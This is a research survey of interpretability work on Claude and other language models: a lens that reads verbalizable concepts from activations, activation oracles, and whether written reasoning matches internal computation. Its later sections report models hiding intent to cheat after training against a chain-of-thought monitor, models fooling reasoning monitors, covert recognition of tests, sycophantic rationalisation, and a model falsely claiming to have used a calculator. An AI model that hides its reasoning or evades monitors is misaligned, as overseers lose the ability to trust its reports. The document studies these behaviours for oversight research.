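| J-space part of the probe | 61 |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6 |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space. J-space has some built-in advantage, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. But the lens selects the "ant" direction for making the model say "ant", and the model's answer in these tests was a different output, "6".

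### One swap, many questions

A concept is more useful to a model if every later component can read it in the same form. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap gave the right answer for China each time.

Results were less consistent in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. Of the 192 trials, 76 gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of the 48 country trials and in none of the number trials. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, with more from months.

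Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For numbers, the model may calculate outside J-space, or its internal representation of seven may not match the vector for the token "seven". The experiment is therefore strong evidence that countries have a shared, reusable representation, but not that all concepts do.

The model's weights offer some further support. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplifies the output directions of individual neurons. Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors between positions especially accurately. When the researchers ablated the top 1 per cent of these heads, only 67 per cent of the leading J-lens words stayed among the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they ablated randomly chosen heads. The model's next-token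 prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

### Following a sum through the layers

The lens can also show the order in which a model computes things. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Solving this step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers appears in the lens during roughly the first third of the network. All three then rise together until they separate around layer 71. 21 reaches first place, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers.

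Swaps of number words failed completely, so the readout alone might not reflect the numbers the model calculates with. The researchers also patched activations and found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it. According to Nanda, they got the same layers without the lens, using concept vectors made from differences between average activations. This makes it much less likely that the sequence is an artifact of the lens. However, neither the arithmetic result nor the one on rhymes replicated in Qwen. Nanda thinks this could be due to a weaker model or a mistake in the replication.

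### Flexible and automatic use

A model can use the same information in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the language's name in J-space, for example "Spanish" for "French". The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
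| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, but the model relied on it only for the first three. The model must have used some other representation of Spanish to continue the text.

The researchers describe the swap in this experiment as covering the question's tokens, so the model may still have picked up the language from the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by applying the swap at every position. Sonnet read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked how long a line was, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number.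 But when the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. In that case the lens showed no numbers, although the model must keep track of the length to know where to break the line.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use J-space for flexible tasks, in which the prompt determines what to do with a concept, but not for well-practised, "automatic" operations. This fits both experiments, though they concede they can't predict which tasks will need J-space. If "automatic" just means that a task survives interference with J-space, calling the task automatic doesn't explain why it survives.

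Training may also affect when a concept enters J-space. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro-2.6B, the language of a passage was easier to read with the lens when the task required that information, but in a version fine-tuned for reasoning, it was always readable. The study presents this single comparison only as a lead.

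The same concept can also have different effects at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early part of the workspace layers (38 to 54) hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Ablating "France" in later layers made the word less likely in both cases. The early representation seems to help the model suppress the obvious answer.

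### What the model loses without J-space

To test J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, the model had often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as a botanist's nationality, and gave a plausible but generic word instead.

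They then tested Sonnet on 14 tasks. It did almost as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, grammaticality, picking the odd one out and finding an answer in a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, simple ciphers and sonnets. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once.

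This broadly supports the idea that J-space carries intermediate steps. However, in the first group of tasks the model mostly chooses between options or copies words from a passage, while in the second it has to produce its own words. Trivia also doesn't fit the researchers' account well, because they regard recalling a single fact as automatic, and many trivia questions require little else. The ablation may therefore harm open-ended word choice as well as reasoning. Comparing multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same analogies would help separate these effects.

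### What assistant training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found a working J-space in the base model too, so training a model to predict text is enough to produce one. Assistant training mainly changed what the J-space contained.

In one prompt, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and adds "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the assistant model's lens showed "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was an ordinary 1,000 mg, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both models went on to give similar replies, but the base model tended not to represent the content of its reply until its own turn. The same difference appeared in nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement and ten that described a hazard.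 Both sets are small, and the researchers chose the words to look for.

Assistant training also caused the lens to show words that seem to comment on the model's own output. When the model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high just before its reply. When the researchers made it begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the lens showed "BUT", though the model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases.

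In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. In the assistant model, words beginning with "fail" and "damn" also appeared, in 93 and 82 per cent of trials, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The assistant model may have noticed its failure, but the instruction itself could also have brought up these words, and the researchers didn't test whether failing caused them. They later used J-space to change a model's behaviour by training it on reflections that it would write only if interrupted.

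### Comparison with a theory of the brain

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately, and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them. Anthropic asked Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, for a response. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calls the finding a landmark but lists several differences from the brain. J-space has no dedicated units, since the same neurons also carry everything else. A model also lacks the feedback loops that keep a thought active in the brain.

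Another proposed difference is capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, while people can hold only three or four items in mind. But these vectors overlap in meaning. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including ones it had not reached yet. The model evidently represented the category, which the lens could only show as a list of its members.

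Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, a stimulus's sudden, all-or-nothing entry into human awareness. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal. They measured this without the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where J-space becomes readable. None of this settles whether a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

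### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so its closest match for the unspoken step "photosynthesis" was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens, which averages activations from passages that end just before a given word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's computation, which changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. However, researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses concepts that span several tokens.

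The concepts the lens can find therefore depend partly on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that this token and three similar ones tended to appear in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against them made Qwen more likely to miss puns, for instance by replying to a joke about boiled eggs with nutritional advice. An English vocabulary would probably have no single token for such a concept, even if the model represented it. These results are preliminary, and the prompts were hand-picked.

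The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. These early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read what is there because it uses a single matrix to approximate the computation in all the later layers.

The lens also only lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model connects them. This matters especially for analogies, because "Athens", "Greece", "Beijing" and "China" could all appear in the list whether or not the model had matched Athens with Beijing.

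### How the lens could be tried on analogies

Research with the lens seems to have dealt only a little with analogies so far. Completing them was one of the tasks on which performance fell in the ablation test, but no published study appears to have used the lens to read or swap the relation in an analogy.

A simple test could use the prompt "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to". At the final "to", a model that has extracted the relation might have "country" in J-space before "China" appears. Finding "capital" there would be weak evidence of this, because Athens and Beijing are both capitals in any analogy. Researchers could compare this prompt with "Athens is to Europe as Beijing is to", for which "continent" should replace "country". They would also need to rule out chance. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses the lens to look for the unspoken step in two-hop questions, subtracts how often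 an irrelevant control appears. If the expected words appeared, replacing "country" with "continent" in J-space during the first prompt should change the answer from "China" to "Asia".

If they did not, the model might still represent the relation in a form that no word describes. For example, Nadaf's steering vectors mostly produced meaningless words when passed through the unembedding. The J-lens might decode them better because it corrects for changes between layers, and it would be easy to check whether it does.

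He and Wu (2026) argue in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that even a successful swap can be ambiguous. They built a small language model in which one module tracks who holds an object and another tracks where each person is. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu replaced the first module's message in the first story with its message from the second story, then asked where the football was. The answer should be "room" if the message has no effect, "kitchen" if the message already contains the final answer, and "hospital" if the message contains only "Bill" and the other module looks up where Bill is in the first story.

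The main models gave this third kind of answer in 97 per cent of cases. Two further models differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers while the other combined the message with its own knowledge. Both models had the same accuracy and gave the same results under ablation and an ordinary swap.

The same design would suit analogies. Researchers could take the J-space part of the activation at the final "to" of "Paris is to Europe as Cairo is to" and put it into the Athens prompt in place of the original. If the model still answered "China", the change would have had no effect. "Africa" would mean that the transplanted part already contained the answer, or that it contained Cairo as well as the relation. "Asia" would mean that the model had applied the transplanted relation to Beijing. Repeating this layer by layer could show where the model turns the relation into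 an answer.

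## Whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal states

A model's explanation of how it completed the Athens sentence may have little to do with what happened in its activations. If asked, it might write, as a person would, that Athens is the capital of Greece, so it looked for the country whose capital is Beijing.

Written reasoning can relate to a computation in three ways:

- It carries out the computation if the model writes it before the answer and the answer depends on it.
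- It reports the computation if it correctly describes steps that took place in the activations.
- It rationalises the answer if the model got there by another route and the text only makes the answer look reasonable.

We can't tell from the wording which of these a text is doing. "6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1" could be doing any of them. A text can also do two at once, for example when a model writes down a result it has just computed and then uses it in the next step.

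### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used attribution graphs to trace antonyms in three languages, also traced how the model added 36 and 59. Asked for the sum in one word, the model answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One added roughly 36 and roughly 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

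The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is a rationalisation, because it was written after the answer and doesn't match the paths in the graph. Attribution graphs leave out part of the computation, so the model might also have a carrying step that the researchers missed. But they confirmed that the last-digit path matters by testing the same features in another prompt, where they helped the model to predict the year 1995. Replacing the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

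The mismatch is not very surprising, because nothing in the training requires the model's explanation of addition to match how it adds. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, and it learned to add because that helped it predict numbers.

Studies of other models also found methods that differ from the one taught in schools. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models store numbers on spirals and add by combining them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 445 + 155, for instance, the tens add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only because the ones carry. The school method handles this because it starts with the ones. The models failed where carries cascade, mostly in sums of more than two numbers.

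### Steps written before the answer

The Anthropic study also looked at problems in which Haiku wrote its steps before answering. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, so the text matched the mechanism. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

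In a third version, the user said they got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to fit it. On the square root problem, the model found that the root of 64 is 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

Anyone can run this last test without access to the activations, but they have to guess what is influencing the model. The researchers didn't have to guess here because they had planted the hint themselves.

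### Asking a second model about an activation

To check written reasoning more generally, researchers would like to turn activations into sentences. Patchscopes does this with an unmodified model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the model's activations.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

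h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then h has a length of 5 and h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

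To check an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers that aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For open models, the oracle got about 14 per cent of the facts right, while an untrained copy got about 5 per cent.

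These results show that the oracle can get information from activations, but most of its answers were wrong. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it answers just as readily when it has little information. It also starts as a copy of the model it examines, which can be a problem if that model already has a hidden quirk. In a separate experiment, oracles trained from such models rarely identified the quirk.

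### Reading the state or recovering the text

An oracle may also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, and much of an oracle's training consists of learning to recover those words. An oracle could therefore reconstruct the text and guess the answer from it, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes tests that an oracle cannot pass by relying on the text alone. In one, a model received either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary number missing. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning for both versions. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions.

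This suggests that the oracle relied mostly on the words. However, the activations at such phrases may not contain information about the missing number, in which case even a perfect oracle would fail. A probe trained on the same activations could help determine whether they do.

The oracle was also asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were correct and specific, and only about 5 per cent remained after excluding cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In another test, the oracle had to predict the results of sums and kept answering 10 and 12, even when the correct result was −8,369.

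Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, fixed some of these problems. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from the model's activations on the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. This change brought the largest single improvement. The new oracle gave less vague answers and made up less.

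They also argue that earlier tests were partly unfair, because the oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. When the original oracle had to detect whether a model was adapting its answer to please the user, it was right only 50 per cent of the time, but it would have picked the flattering answer out of a pair 83 per cent of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had also used this pairwise score, on a similar task, and got only 60 per cent, so the bias towards "No" doesn't explain all of their results.

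Asking the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the words on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. Agreement filters out random guesses but not consistent mistakes, so an oracle that answered 10 to every sum would still pass.

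### Translating activations into text and back

An oracle answers only the questions that researchers think of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor, which sees only the text, turns it back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error

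L = E‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

The score is the share of the variance in activations that the reconstructions explain:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − average h‖²

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and L is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

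The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

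The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. The verbalizer is a language model, so it writes fluently whether or not the activation supports what it writes. The reward also applies to the description as a whole, so an invented Korean source may survive training if it helps the reconstructor arrive at "Korean history". The researchers found some evidence for this. Deleting false statements on the right topic damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though deleting true statements damaged it most.

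Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only statements about the text. It is much harder to establish whether the same patterns hold for statements about the model's beliefs or plans.

Interventions can partly check whether a description matches the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but only about half of the attempts worked cleanly. So the description captured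 something that influenced the rhyme, though not necessarily the whole plan.

### How training changes the match

Training can make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, the model gets more reward by taking it and leaving it out of the text. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, reports experiments that found this effect. A small amount of training against a monitor that read the reasoning made models more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, models kept cheating but left their intention to cheat out of their reasoning. OpenAI therefore suggested that developers might have to accept some bad behaviour to keep the reasoning readable.

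Other pressures can make reasoning harder to follow. In a task that involved tracking coin flips, a length penalty led a model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking.

Anthropic's reflection training uses what a model would write to change what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the researchers hadn't trained that behaviour. After training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement.

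This is good evidence that what a model is prepared to write can affect what it does silently. The reversal is most convincing if the same ablation has little effect before training, since removing "honest" might make any model behave worse. Even then, the result doesn't show that the reflections are accurate reports. A model could learn to state good principles and act on them more often, but still misdescribe why it acted in a particular case.

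### When written reasoning is good evidence

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This fits the finding that, without J-space, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its maths ability when it could write out its steps.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses an experiment in which two Gemini models had to solve difficult science questions while making their reasoning look as if it was about a different science. Neither could fool a monitor without becoming considerably less accurate. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which summarises Google's safety report, the newer Gemini 4 Argon model can often fool monitors when it has a reason to, but doing so still makes it worse at hard tasks. As models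 learn to do more in a single pass through their layers, fewer tasks will require written steps, so this protection will apply to fewer tasks.

Written reasoning also takes little effort to read. Bauer and colleagues concede that in many but not all settings, reading it gives the same insight as using their oracle.

The case against relying on a model's written reasoning is that models leave out factors that affect their answers. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen 3 32B changed its answer to a moral question when the user expressed a preference. In the examples they studied, its reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the user. They selected prompts where the answer reliably changed, so we can't infer from these examples how often this happens.

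In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions from the autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Because one description is enough to count a transcript, false alarms are more likely. If one description in 1,000 were wrong, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be counted by mistake. But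 only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted also fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method also misses cases. On a test involving blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the descriptions.

A model can also reason correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated 24 again and again and still gave 48 as its answer. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer during training.

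Therefore, if a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, it probably is, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it isn't.

### How to test the explanation of an analogy

No published study appears to have compared a model's explanation of an analogy with the mechanism that produced its answer. The patching experiments on analogies didn't include explanations, and the studies of written reasoning mostly used arithmetic, prompts containing hints, and safety tests.

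The Athens sentence would suit such a study. Researchers could run the model on "Athens is to Europe as Beijing is to", copy the activation that carries the relation, and patch it into a run on the original prompt, which has "Greece" instead of "Europe". If the model then answers "Asia", they could ask it why, leaving the patch in place so that later tokens can still draw on it. If the explanation mentions continents, the model might be reporting the relation it used, but it could also have inferred that relation from the word "Asia".

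Researchers could test whether the model's explanations depend on the relation inside it or only on the visible text by inserting "Asia" as the answer in a run without the patch and asking the same question. If the model mentioned continents in 70 per cent of patched runs and 65 per cent of these control runs, nearly all of its explanations could be rationalisations based on the visible text. If the figures were 70 and 20 per cent, the explanations would depend on the internal relation.

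Another version would have the model write its reasoning before answering. Researchers could change "Greece is the country Athens is in" to "Europe is the continent Athens is in" and let the model finish. If its answer switches from "China" to "Asia", the answer depends on the written text, but if it stays "China", the text had little effect. They would need to repeat this with many analogies, including some that the model can complete without the first pair. If the model cites the relation just as often when explaining those, its explanations can't be used to tell whether it used the analogy or a shortcut.
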